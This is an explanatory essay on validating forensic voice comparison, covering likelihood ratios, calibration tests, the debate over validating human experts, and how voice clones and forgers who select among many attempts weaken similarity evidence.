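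The procedure starts with pairs of recordings, some from the same speaker and some from different speakers, and the system must have no access to the answers. In each pair, one recording should match the conditions of the questioned recording and the other those of the known recording. For the school case, that means pairing short, shouted telephone calls with long interviews. The speakers should represent the relevant population, and there should be enough of them, though the paper doesn't give a number. Testing the system on speakers whose voices helped to train or calibrate it makes the results look better than they should, so the test should exclude those speakers unless the examiner repeatedly recalibrates the system, each time leaving out the speakers being compared.

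The authors acknowledge that deciding whether the data are close enough to the case is a subjective judgment. They want the examiner to tell the court this, give reasons, and describe the data in enough detail that another expert could disagree. The judgment comes before the system has compared the recordings in the case, so a wish for a particular result is less likely to influence it.

An examiner may rely on an earlier validation if its conditions were similar enough to those of the case, or estimate performance from several earlier validations. If none is adequate, the examiner should collect suitable data and run a new test. If that is impossible, the advice is to stop before running the system on the recordings in the case. The examiner should also stop if the test shows poor calibration.

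The passing mark is a Cllr of 1, which sounds lenient. The justification is that a weak but well-calibrated system gives LRs close to 1, and weak evidence is still evidence. Five independent pieces of evidence with an LR of 3 each have a combined LR of 243. Dismissing each piece because it is weak is the defense attorney's fallacy. The argument is sound for a well-calibrated system, but Cllr is an average, so a system could pass and still give courts misleading LRs for some group of speakers within the population.

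Other forensic fields have since adopted much of this approach. In the abstract of a June 2026 keynote, AUDIAS, a speech research group in Madrid, lists forensic chemistry and DNA profiling among the fields that have taken up calibration and related methods from speaker recognition.

### One validation in full

*Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System* (Weber, Enzinger and colleagues, 2022) describes a good example of the procedure, a test run for a real case in Australia. The system uses a neural network trained on about a million recordings of some 6,000 speakers. The network reduces a recording of any length to 512 numbers, called an x-vector, which should depend more on the speaker than on the words or the microphone. Later stages reduce these to 120 numbers, calculate a raw score for each pair of recordings, and calibrate the score by logistic regression.

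The researchers first tested the system on a public benchmark modeled on a different case with poorer recordings. One was a 46-second landline call with voices in the background, and the other was an interview in an echoing room. They formed 111 same-speaker and 6,720 different-speaker pairs from recordings of 61 men. The Cllr was 0.208, equal to the best previously published result for that benchmark.

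The researchers were preparing for a case involving women speaking Australian English who had telephoned call centers from mobile phones. They used a database with recordings of 233 female Australian English speakers, each recorded at least twice, about a week or more apart. They chose 125 of the women at random to train the later stages of the system and kept 108 for calibration and testing. For each comparison, they left the speakers involved out of the calibration data. The original recordings were of high quality, so the researchers ran them through software that imitates mobile and landline transmission and the compression used at the call centers. They made three versions of the recordings for the questioned side and cut these to lengths between 5 and 180 seconds. Each combination of version and length gave 108 same-speaker and 11,556 different-speaker comparisons. A parallel test used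 169 men, 78 of them for calibration and testing.

| Speech in the questioned recording | Cllr, women | Cllr, men |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.37–0.46 | 0.33–0.38 |
| 10 seconds | 0.24–0.35 | 0.16–0.25 |
| 20 seconds | 0.18–0.21 | 0.10–0.14 |
| 30 seconds | 0.12–0.15 | 0.09–0.10 |
| 60 seconds | 0.11–0.12 | 0.07–0.09 |
| 180 seconds | 0.07–0.10 | 0.06–0.08 |

The ranges cover the three versions of the telephone conditions. Even five seconds of speech carried useful information, and results improved little beyond about 60 seconds for men or 90 for women. The researchers could not tell why the men's results were better. The network may be biased toward men's voices, women's voices may be harder to tell apart, or the larger group of women may have contained more similar voices.

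The table is of little use for assessing a man shouting threats. The school call's eleven seconds of speech would seem to place it near the second row, with a Cllr of roughly 0.2, but the examiners in the Australian case had cut out every passage in which the speaker raised her voice or sounded agitated, and they chose test recordings to resemble what remained. Vocal effort can greatly affect accuracy. Klug and colleagues cite experiments by Kelly and Hansen in which comparing whispered with normal speech raised the EER to about 20%, while comparing whispers with whispers kept it below 8%.

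For questioned recordings of 30 seconds or more, Weber and colleagues conclude from a Tippett plot that the tests would support LRs into the thousands for the same speaker and into the tens of thousands for different speakers. The second figure is less well supported than the first. By the rule of probability above, an LR of 1/10,000 or lower should occur in no more than one in 10,000 same-speaker pairs, and the test had only 108 such pairs. LRs that extreme depend on the calibration line staying straight where there are almost no data to check it.

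The study was still careful. Different people prepared the questioned and known recordings, so neither could form an impression of whether the voices matched. In the case, the examiners averaged seven known recordings, while most test speakers had only two, so the tests probably understated the system's performance. The researchers were testing their own system, but they published the data, so anyone who doubts the result can run another system on the same recordings.

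### Validating human experts

Most speaker comparisons still depend on a trained listener's judgment, according to *From understanding to justifying*, an article on AI in forensic evaluation. In *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes (2023) argue that the expert is the method, since she chooses which features of the voice to examine, in which passages and with what software settings. They propose testing the expert's competence, because testing each feature separately would be a huge task and would still leave out the judgment that combines them.

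They tried this on Kirchhübel herself. A panel chose one pair of recordings from nine candidates. In one recording, a man reported a crime to a police call handler, and in the other, a man asked a car dealership about buying a car. Kirchhübel treated the pair as a real case and found "moderately strong support" for a single speaker. Foulkes analyzed the pair without knowing the answer or having read her report, and found "moderate support". Both were right, and their measurements agreed closely. The exercise cost her small firm about 5% of its annual turnover.

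Morrison objected in a letter entitled *A single test pair does not a method validation make* (2023). He thought a practical test would need pairs from between the upper tens and the lower hundreds of speakers. If listening experts can't complete such a test, he argued, automatic systems under human supervision should replace them. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* supports this position by citing President Obama's science advisers, who wrote that neither training nor experience can substitute for an empirical demonstration of accuracy.

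Kirchhübel and her coauthors replied in *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* that one comparison takes an expert at least ten hours. Testing 100 same-speaker and 100 different-speaker pairs would therefore take 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks, and would have to be repeated for each new type of case. They also pointed out that the Consensus covers only systems with numerical output. They had offered the single pair as one item in a portfolio of exercises that an expert would build up over a career. They argued that without listening experts, many cases would go unexamined, because the recordings are too poor for automatic systems or because nobody has the data to validate those systems.

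German experience supports that last argument. Klug and colleagues report that over 15 years, only 10% to 20% of the speaker comparisons at the Federal Criminal Police Office met its requirements for automatic analysis. English courts have also been cautious. In *R v Slade* (2015), the Court of Appeal declined to admit an automatic comparison, though it did not rule out such evidence in general.

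But evidence of accuracy is necessary even when it is hard to collect. A coin toss would have given the right answer in Kirchhübel's test half the time. Both recordings came from the same man, so the test could not have produced a false identification, which is the more dangerous error. Even 100 correct answers in a row on different-speaker pairs would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a false identification rate of up to 3%. Foulkes's review shows that a second expert could follow and reproduce the analysis, but two experts with similar training can share a mistaken idea of how rare a feature is.

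A portfolio could become real evidence if it included enough different-speaker pairs and if experts pooled their results. The United Kingdom had about nine analysts in private practice when Kirchhübel and her coauthors wrote. If they divided 200 comparisons among themselves, each analyst would need about 220 hours, which is feasible over several years. The result would describe the group, and a court would still have to ask whether the testifying expert was typical of it. Government laboratories in Europe already pool anonymous results in this way.

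The difficulty of the tests matters too. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, discuss a recent proficiency test in which firearms examiners had a false-positive rate of nearly 20%. They stress that the design and scoring of such tests determine what the results can show. Until there are better figures for listening experts, courts should be told plainly that these experts' conclusions rest on experience.

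### Tests without forgers

Every recording in the Australian validation was of a person speaking in their own voice, and none was computer-generated. The 11,556 different-speaker comparisons show how often one woman's ordinary speech happens to resemble another's. The German police recordings were closer to real crime, but that test also consisted only of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, with no set of imitations. The error rates and Cllr values from both tests therefore don't measure performance against forgeries.

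The Consensus does not tell examiners to include forged samples in validation. Its main text doesn't mention deception by the speaker. An appendix lists "deliberate disguise" once, with whispering, stress and ill health, as a cause of variation in a person's speech. The document never mentions mimicry, voice cloning or synthetic speech. Disguise also poses the opposite problem from forgery, because a speaker who tries to sound unlike himself makes a true match harder to find, while a forger tries to create a false one.

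More recent work has begun to address this. Yang and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Consensus, call for tests of how well speaker recognition systems withstand synthetic speech. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (2025) reports that such speech significantly degrades the systems forensic laboratories use. The University of Warwick's *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison* describes a research project that treats "known speaker or deepfake?" as a different question from the one examiners have traditionally answered, and notes that laboratories lack robust ways to detect deepfakes.

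Calibration on natural speech doesn't show how well a score separates the real speaker from a clone. In the handbook example, a score of +0.5 becomes an LR of 7.39 because natural different-speaker pairs rarely score that high. A clone that scored +0.5 would get the same LR, even if most clones of that quality scored just as high and the score was useless for telling them from the real speaker.

The Consensus doesn't discuss this situation, but its general rules cover it. Test data must represent whatever could have produced the questioned recording if the known speaker did not. If the suspect in the school case says that somebody cloned his voice, recordings of other men no longer meet that requirement. The examiner would need clones made with software that a forger could plausibly have used, then sent through a telephone line like the school's. Without them, the advice to stop applies to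 the question of whether the voice is the suspect's or a clone, no matter how low the system's Cllr is on natural speech.

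## The forger as a third explanation

Suppose the suspect in the school case agrees that the caller sounds exactly like him, but says a colleague made the call with a clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. An LR of 1,000 against "another man made the call" doesn't address this claim, because the examiner calculated the LR using other men's natural speech, not clones of the suspect's voice.

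The usual pair of propositions doesn't properly cover his story. OSAC's guide describes speaker recognition as determining whether the speakers are likely to be the same or different, but if a colleague typed the threat into a program, there was no second speaker. In their review of the voiceprint's history, Yang and colleagues conclude that examiners now have to consider artificial generation as well as the two natural explanations. This adds a term to the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and even when forgery is unlikely, that term can be much larger than the one for a different speaker.

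### An average over the alternatives

The mathematics comes from engineers who build automatic voice checks for banks and call centers. Their task, called spoofing-robust speaker verification, is to build a system that accepts the customer and rejects both other people and imitations of the customer. *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification* (Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2024) starts from three propositions, exactly one of which is true: the known speaker produced the recording, another person produced it in a natural voice, or it is a forgery.

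Write P(same), P(other) and P(forgery) for the prior probabilities of the three. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the known speaker produced the recording, after the court has heard the voice evidence, are:

posterior odds = P(same) × p(E | same) ÷ [P(other) × p(E | other) + P(forgery) × p(E | forgery)]

The prior odds are P(same) ÷ [P(other) + P(forgery)]. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds leaves the LR:

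LR = p(E | same) ÷ [(1 − ρ) × p(E | other) + ρ × p(E | forgery)]

Here ρ (rho) is P(forgery) ÷ [P(other) + P(forgery)], the share of forgery among the alternatives. The LR's denominator is therefore an average of two likelihoods, weighted by how plausible each alternative was beforehand. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, built a system that outputs the logarithm of this LR. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, point out that the formula gives the ordinary speaker-comparison LR when ρ is 0 and compares the real speaker only with a forgery when ρ is 1.

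Suppose, with invented figures for the school case, that the evidence has a likelihood of 0.8 if the suspect spoke, 0.0008 if another man spoke, and 0.4 if the recording is a clone of the suspect's voice. Clones would then produce a resemblance this close half as often as the suspect himself does.

| Clones as a share of the alternatives | Denominator | LR | LR if the voice were ten times rarer |
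|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0008 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.0048 | 167 | 196 |
| 10% | 0.041 | 20 | 20 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |

At a 1% share, the clones contribute 0.004 to the denominator, about five times as much as the ordinary speakers who make up the other 99%. A share of one in 500 is enough to halve the LR.

Suppose a juror starts with a 50% probability that the suspect called, 45% that another man did, and 5% that the voice was a clone, so that ρ is 10%. After the voice evidence, these probabilities are about 95%, 0.1% and 4.8%. The comparison has nearly ruled out another man but barely changed the probability of a clone.

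### The ceiling

The denominator can't fall below ρ × p(E | forgery), however improbable the evidence becomes for other speakers. The combined LR therefore can't exceed the LR against forgery divided by ρ. In the example, this limit is 2 ÷ ρ, which is 200 if clones are 1% of the alternatives and 20 if they are 10%. If a longer recording or a better system raised the ordinary LR from 1,000 to a million, the combined LR at 10% would rise only from 19.6 to 20.0, unless the improvement also helped to tell the suspect from his clone.

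The stronger the ordinary evidence is, the more firmly someone has to rule out forgery before that evidence can count in full. Balding (2010), in *Interpretation of DNA Evidence*, made a similar point about DNA to speaker-recognition researchers. Two profiles can match because they come from one person, because two people happen to share a profile, or because of an error or tampering. Balding argued that tampering that leads to a match is almost always more probable than a coincidental match, so the tiny probability of coincidence that juries hear is arguably irrelevant. If coincidence has a probability of one in a million and tampering one in 10,000, the likelihood ratio is about 9,900, and refining the DNA profile cannot raise it above 10,000.

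In the same talk, Balding gave a spirit capable of perfect mimicry as an example of an alternative too implausible for an expert to consider. Cloning software is not perfect, but it has made an alternative of that kind much less far-fetched.

### A rare voice is no harder to copy

Rarity strengthens the ordinary LR only against people who might resemble the speaker by chance, and a forger doesn't rely on chance. In the earlier pitch example, a reading 1 Hz above the known speaker's average gave an LR of about 4 for a man who averages 120 Hz and 86 for a man who averages 170 Hz. If a forger aims at the speaker's average and varies around it with a standard deviation of 10 Hz, twice the speaker's own, the chance of the observed reading is about 7.8% for the real speaker and 4.0% for the forger. The LR against forgery is therefore about 2, whichever man the forger is copying.

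If forgers make up 10% of the alternatives, the LR falls from 4.0 to 3.7 for the man at 120 Hz and from 86 to 16 for the man at 170 Hz. The evidence about the unusual voice is still the stronger of the two, but much weaker than before. A forger can learn an unusual pitch from the suspect's recordings as easily as an ordinary one, so the rarity of the voice doesn't answer the claim that it was cloned. A court that hears "very few men sound like this" may well think it does.

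Software may, however, copy some voices badly. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*, plotted the vowels of two speakers beside those of their clones, and one set of clones came much closer to the original than the other. They suspected that noise in the source recordings and the speaker's dialect had contributed to the poorer copy. A speaker with an unusual dialect may therefore have some protection because he is harder to copy, but an examiner can measure that protection only by making clones of him, not by assessing typicality.

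### How signature examiners treat forgery

Signature examiners have long treated forgery as the usual alternative to a genuine signature because people rarely write someone else's signature by accident. *How to account for the possibility of disguise when assessing signature comparisons* (Marquis, Hicks and Mazzella, 2021) discusses a fictional case with two propositions: Mr. Jones wrote the signature, or an unknown person simulated (imitated) it. The findings are almost certain if he wrote it and have a probability of 0.001 if someone simulated it, so the LR is about 1,000. This resembles the LR in the school case, but Marquis and colleagues justify the small denominator by the signature's complexity, which makes it hard to copy, rather than by how few people happen to write that way.

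Researchers who build automatic signature systems test both kinds of alternative. *Signature Forgery Detection* (2025) defines random forgeries as signatures unrelated to the genuine writer, and skilled forgeries as the careful work of forgers who had genuine samples to copy. Despite the name, a random forgery can be another person's ordinary signature, so it corresponds to the different-speaker pairs in a voice test.

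Such tests now cover large collections. *Online Signature Verification Using Augmented Path Signature and T-Mamba* (2026) reports results for both kinds of forgery on data that include DeepSignDB, a benchmark of 69,972 signatures from 1,526 writers. Error rates can be considerably higher for skilled forgeries than for random ones. *Online Handwritten Signature Verification Based on Temporal-Spatial Graph Attention Transformer* (2025) describes a system that, with one genuine signature for reference, had an equal error rate of about 2.3% on random forgeries and 8.2% on skilled ones. With four reference signatures, the rates were about 1.3% and 6.2%. In the one-reference test, with the threshold set separately for each kind of forgery, the system accepted genuine signatures about 43 times as often as random forgeries but only about 11 times as often as skilled ones.

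*GAFSV-Net* (2026) reports error rates of at most 3.78% for random forgeries on every data set it used. For skilled forgeries, the rate was 2.97% on the easiest set and 5.57% on another. The paper attributes the remaining errors to forgers who reproduce the pen's general path but not the fine changes in pressure and angle. A digital tablet records those details, while a scan of ink on paper shows only their traces, so error rates would probably be higher for a disputed will.

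A voice laboratory that tests only natural speech has the equivalent of the random-forgery rate, but not the error rate for synthetic speech made to imitate a particular speaker. The signature results can't be used to calculate that second rate, because human forgers and speech programs fail in different ways, but they do show that one rate can't be substituted for the other.

### Human mimics

Voice examiners had reason to consider imitation long before voice cloning existed. Later experiments give a more moderate picture than Kersta's claim that imitation made essentially no difference. Yang and colleagues cite Delvaux and colleagues (2017), who found that people with no special skill changed their voices when asked to impersonate someone, though the acoustic changes were limited. Some features of a voice are easier to control than others. Anatomy, long habit and language background may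 keep the rest from changing.

This supports a low likelihood for a human mimic in most cases, though not zero. The experiment used non-experts, so it doesn't show what a practiced impersonator can do, and a brother or a colleague from the same town starts much closer to the target. If a human mimic would produce the evidence in the school case with a probability of 0.02, instead of the clone's 0.4, and mimics made up 10% of the alternatives, the LR would be about 294, compared with 20 if they were clones. An examiner who ignored mimics would have overstated the evidence by a factor of about three, which is a serious error, but the evidence would still be strong.

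The limits on human mimics don't apply to voice clones, because a speech program has no vocal tract of its own and no lifelong speech habits to suppress. If both kinds of forgery are possible in a case, the denominator needs a separate term for each.

### Who supplies the weight on forgery?

The first objection is that ρ is a prior probability, and prior probabilities are for the court to decide. Balding thought that jurors should combine the chance of error with the chance of coincidence, using information from experts. A phonetician has no special knowledge of whether the suspect's colleague hates him or owns recordings of him.

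The objection is correct about the single combined number. Wang and colleagues note that no rearrangement of the formula separates ρ from the LRs. Engineers get around this by fixing the priors in advance. Tan and colleagues use benchmark priors of 94.05% for the real customer, 0.95% for another person and 5% for a forgery, so forgeries make up 84% of the alternatives. With the likelihoods from the school case, that would give an LR of 2.4. Those priors may suit a voice login under attack, but an examiner who used them in court would be deciding a large part of the case.

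The expert can instead report a separate LR for each pair of propositions. In the school case, the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect spoke as if another man did, and twice as probable if he spoke as if the recording is a clone. Neither number contains ρ. A court that has settled on a weight can combine them:

1 ÷ LR = (1 − ρ) ÷ 1,000 + ρ ÷ 2

The expert would have to warn the court not to multiply the two numbers. Multiplication works for independent pieces of evidence about the same two propositions, such as a voice comparison and a face comparison that both test whether the person is the customer. Wang and colleagues explain that the alternatives differ here. Multiplying 1,000 by 2 gives 2,000, but the true combined LR always lies between 2 and 1,000.

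Some forensic scientists dislike this kind of report. Marquis and colleagues considered giving two LRs for a signature, one assuming Mr. Jones had disguised his writing and one assuming he had not. They doubted that a judge would use the pair coherently and preferred to split the proposition inside a single LR. Hughes and Rhodes (2018) worry in *Questions, propositions and assessing different levels of evidence* that the defense could pick whichever conclusion suits it.

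Despite these drawbacks, a single LR is worse when its value depends so heavily on the weight. Assuming a 50% chance of disguise lowered the LR only from 1,000 to 500 in the signature example, but assuming a 50% chance of cloning in the school case would lower it from 1,000 to 4. Hallema (2025), in a thesis on DNA evidence, shows that ignoring priors and assuming equal ones can both produce misleading conclusions.

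The expert could add a short table showing the combined LR for several values of ρ, which makes selective quotation harder for either side. *How to answer the question of error margin in forensic signature examination* (Marquis, Cadola and colleagues, 2017) describes a precedent from a real Swiss signature case. The examiner's LR was 1/70, favoring simulation. The court had asked for the probability of a mistake, so the examiner showed it the results for three possible prior odds and left the choice among them to the court. Prior odds of 9 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 9 that Mr. Jones had signed led to probabilities of 88.6%, 98.6% and 99.8% that he had not.

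Timing is a harder problem, because an examiner will often have to report before anyone has mentioned cloning. In the experience of Hughes and Rhodes, British examiners receive a well-formed defense proposition in fewer than 5% of criminal cases, and it usually arrives close to the trial. Examiners normally finish their reports between six weeks and 18 months before trial. At a minimum, the examiner should state in the report that the LR assumes natural speech, so that nobody later uses it to rebut a claim that the voice was cloned.

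### Two examinations of one recording

The second objection is that detecting forgery is a job for authentication specialists, who check whether a recording is what it appears to be by looking for signs of editing, processing or artificial generation. The voice examiner's job is to assess whose voice is on the recording. On this view, if a specialist has cleared the recording, the examiner can return to the usual two propositions.

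Yang and colleagues agree that reports should keep the two examinations apart, but they say that authentication does not establish where the resemblance came from. In the school case, for example, the colleague may have played a voice clone down the telephone. If so, the school's system recorded a real call, and the file would be original and unedited even though the suspect had not spoken.

A detector, which classifies speech as human or synthetic, tests for forgery more directly than a similarity score does. But its result and the similarity score come from the same recording and are not independent. In *A Probabilistic Fusion Framework for Spoofing Aware Speaker Verification*, Zhang, Zhu and Duan (2022) first combined a speaker-comparison system with a detector by multiplying their output probabilities, which assumes that the two judgments are conditionally independent. They generally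 got better results when they dropped that assumption and adjusted the detector to take account of the speaker score.

Multiplying probabilities can mislead a court, as this invented example shows. Suppose that half of all voice clones are good and half are poor. 70% of the good clones resemble the suspect as closely as the questioned recording does, and 50% pass the detector. For the poor clones, both figures are 10%. Overall, 40% of clones are close enough and 30% pass, and multiplying these rates gives 12% for clones that do both. The correct figure is 18%, because clones that sound like the suspect are also more likely to pass. If 72% of real recordings of the suspect do both, the likelihood ratio favouring a real recording over a clone is 4, not 6.

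The detector has still helped, since the LR against a clone was only 2 without it. If clones are 10% of the alternatives and the detector passes 90% of natural recordings regardless of the speaker, the combined LR rises from about 20 to about 39, which is still far below 1,000.

A general detector also doesn't take into account who is speaking. Kurnaz and colleagues show that its result can replace the LR against forgery only if it responds the same way to the real speaker as to other people. The 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it does. The vowel in "foot" separated real from cloned speech best for every speaker, but the second-best vowel varied between speakers. Different specialists can carry out the two examinations, but someone has to test both methods together on clones of the suspect, or at least of people who speak like him.

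### Which forgers?

The last objection is practical. There is no population of forgers for an examiner to sample in the way he can record a sample of Australian men. The likelihood of the evidence under forgery depends on the software the forger used, which recordings of the suspect he had, and how much effort he made. That likelihood may change when a company releases a new version of the software.

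Signature examiners can directly estimate the probability of the findings under simulation by asking many people to imitate the genuine signatures and counting how many imitations have the features of the disputed one, as Marquis and colleagues explain in their 2017 article. This takes so much time and money that examiners seldom do it and rely on training and experience instead. In the Swiss case, the examiner simply assigned a probability of 0.7.

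The same experiment is much easier to run with voices, because the forger is a program. In a 2025 study, Yang and colleagues used two commercial programs to produce more than 1,500 sentences imitating six speakers. *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, by Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes of the University of York, describes a set built around 16 speakers of four varieties of English. It includes clones that read out a text and clones made by converting one person's speech into another's voice. The researchers chose ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator, because it is widely used and needs no specialist knowledge, which makes it a plausible tool for misuse. Their choice in effect defines a relevant population of clones that an ordinary person could make with an ordinary product. As with "Australian men", the examiner should disclose this judgment, and the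 other side may dispute it.

The defense may answer that this forger was better equipped. The examiner can then assume that a clone is as likely as the suspect himself to produce the evidence, which makes the LR against a clone 1. In the school case, the combined LR would then be about 91 if clones are 1% of the alternatives and 9.9 if they are 10%. This calculation requires no sample of forgers. If the rest of the evidence makes cloning so unlikely that even these figures leave little doubt, the quality of the software hardly matters.

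The claim may be impossible to test if the examiner cannot obtain the alleged program or anything like it. The examiner then has no measured likelihood to put in the denominator and should say so. Hughes and Rhodes mention the similar case of a defendant who blames a named person of whom no recording exists. The LR of 1,000 would still be valid evidence against the explanation that another man was speaking, but not against the explanation that the voice was cloned.

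## What optimizing for similarity does to the evidence

In the school case, a clone of the suspect had a likelihood of 0.4, against 0.8 for the suspect himself. Those numbers are inventions, and a real forger would try to raise the first one. An argument with four premises suggests that he can often raise it until the resemblance hardly separates the man from the clone:

1. A result supports "genuine" over "forged" only as far as it is more probable for a genuine item than for a forged one.
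2. The forger makes many attempts and uses one that scores well.
3. The forger can see the score that the examiner will use, or a good approximation of it.
4. Nothing keeps forgeries from scoring as well as genuine items.

If all this is true, forgeries pass a similarity check about as often as genuine items do, so a pass is hardly evidence against forgery.

The first premise only restates the definition of a likelihood ratio, so there is little to dispute in it, but an examiner can apply it too coarsely by considering only that the recording passed. That leaves out the exact score and everything the score doesn't measure, which may be evidence for or against forgery even when the pass itself isn't. The other premises are factual claims, and each is false in some cases.

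### One percent, 300 times

Suppose a check passes 95% of genuine recordings of a speaker and 1% of the clones that a certain program makes of him. For a clone picked at random, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 95. But suppose the forger makes 300 clones, scores them all and sends the best. If each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The clone he sends therefore passes about 95% of the time, as often as a genuine recording, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

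| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes | LR of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0 |

The program and the check are the same in every row. A laboratory could measure the 1% exactly, using one clone per trial, and still overstate the evidence against this forger by a factor of 95.

A more patient forger keeps going until a clone passes, which takes 100 attempts on average, and sends nothing else. Every forgery of his that reaches an examiner then passes. A failed check would even favor "genuine" over "forged", because he would have thrown that recording away. (It would also favor another man over the suspect, so it would not help the prosecution much.)

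In *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020) use a separate false alarm rate for forgeries when testing voice logins. This is a large improvement on a single error rate, but it is still a rate per attempt unless the test lets the forger discard his failures.

The arithmetic holds only if attempts succeed or fail independently. If the 1% arises because the program copies one voice in a hundred well and always fails with the rest, 300 attempts at one of the difficult voices are no better than one. Real programs probably make some errors that change from one attempt to the next and others that recur every time. Testers can measure the mix by scoring many clones of the same person.

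Some forgers don't select among attempts at all. Somebody who types a threat into a commercial program and sends the first result has made one attempt, so the 1% figure is right for him. An examiner rarely knows how many attempts a forger would have made, so it is safer to report how the likelihood ratio changes with that number.

### What the forger can see

A forger who makes three hundred clones but can't tell which is best has to choose blindly, and his chance of passing is still 1%. If he has his own scoring program, his chance depends on how well it agrees with the examiner's. If the clone it ranks first passes the examiner's check half the time, a pass has an LR of 1.9. If that clone passes only a tenth of the time, the LR is 9.5.

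Whether a laboratory's check is safe from a forger with public software depends on how much the check and that software agree about cloned voices. Two programs could rank natural voices almost identically and still disagree about cloned ones, if each overlooks different faults. So a laboratory can't establish whether its check is safe by comparing it with the public software on ordinary recordings.

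In the school case, the forger also couldn't have tuned a clone to match the known recording, because detectives made it two weeks after the call. This protects against a forger who exploits incidental features of one recording, such as a cough or the hum of a room, but much less against one who has other recordings of the suspect. Whatever makes a clone resemble a man's voicemail greeting will mostly make it resemble his interview with the detectives too.

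Features that the forger didn't score offer better protection. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that optimizing a measure that omits relevant features can sacrifice those features heavily for small gains in the score. A forger who maximizes a voice score may produce unnatural breathing, or a phrase the suspect would never use. This is more likely if he adjusts the sound itself to raise the score than if he chooses among 300 finished clones, because choosing leaves each clone's breathing unchanged.

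An examiner who looks at breathing therefore has evidence that the selection hasn't spoiled. It lasts until forgers start to score breathing as well.

### Counterfeiters and police

Whether forgeries can reach the genuine range depends partly on what machines can do, and a well-known theorem covers the extreme case. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a way to train two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images. The discriminator receives equal numbers of genuine and generated samples and estimates the probability that each one is genuine. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

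For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives a sample x the value

D(x) = p(x | genuine) ÷ [p(x | genuine) + p(x | forged)]

This is Bayes' theorem with even prior odds, so D ÷ (1 − D) is the LR. With the school case's likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4, D is two thirds and the LR is 2. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator does best when its samples have the same distribution as the genuine ones. The two likelihoods are then equal for every sample, so D is always one half and the LR is always 1. A more skilled examiner could not do better, because nothing in the samples distinguishes the two sources.

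The theorem describes where a perfect forger would finish. It assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each change to the generator. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the convergence result doesn't apply to the networks people actually train, because training adjusts a network's parameters and cannot adjust the distribution directly. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the same caveat. So premise 4 might hold, but somebody has to check it for each program and each kind of sample. A real detector that keeps outputting one half isn't enough to establish it, since the detector may just be a bad one.

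Goodfellow and colleagues also describe a typical training failure in which the generator produces nearly the same output again and again. An examiner can detect a batch of such forgeries because they are so alike, but may not detect a single one, and a forger who needs to deceive one school once doesn't need variety. If he always sends the same plausible clone, an examiner who has heard it before will recognize it immediately, but to one who hasn't, it will sound like an ordinary recording of the suspect.

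### A limit on every check

Forgeries don't have to be perfect for the evidence to become weak. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive a limit that applies to every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between genuine and forged samples. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they never overlap. "Passes the check" is one such set, so for any check:

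P(pass | genuine) − P(pass | forged) ≤ TV

With a TV of 0.1, a check that passes 95% of genuine samples must also pass at least 85% of forgeries. Sadasivan and colleagues give a limit on the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine sample. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and no detector can exceed 0.5 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Lowest pass rate for forgeries, if 95% of genuine samples pass | Highest LR of a pass | Highest AUROC |
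|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 1.1 | 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 2.1 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 19 | 0.995 |

Even when the two distributions only half overlap, a pass at most roughly doubles the odds that the item is genuine. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that the proof covers any two distributions, including one person's writing and the output of a model trained to mimic it. Nothing in the proof is specific to text, so it also holds for voices.

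The bound is not a general proof that detection is hopeless, for two reasons. First, it doesn't specify how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues found signs that TV shrinks as language models improve, but they relied on simulated data and estimates, and they acknowledge that TV is difficult to measure exactly from a limited number of samples. Second, TV describes the whole distribution, while a court has one item in front of it. If TV is 0.1, one genuine recording in ten might contain something that no forgery ever contains. An examiner who found it would have proof that the recording was genuine, but would have almost nothing to report about the other nine.

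### Adding up small differences

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but think it too pessimistic for many practical purposes. Their example is a social media account that might be run by a person or a program. One post may reveal very little, but small differences add up over the account's hundreds of posts.

Suppose a phrase occurs in 55% of one person's posts and in 45% of the imitations, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is then 0.1. An investigator judges a set of posts genuine if more than half contain the phrase, and imitations otherwise.

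| Independent samples | Share of wrong decisions | LR if a genuine account gives the expected count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1.2 (if the phrase occurs) |
| 100 | 16% | 7.4 |
| 400 | 2% | about 3,000 |
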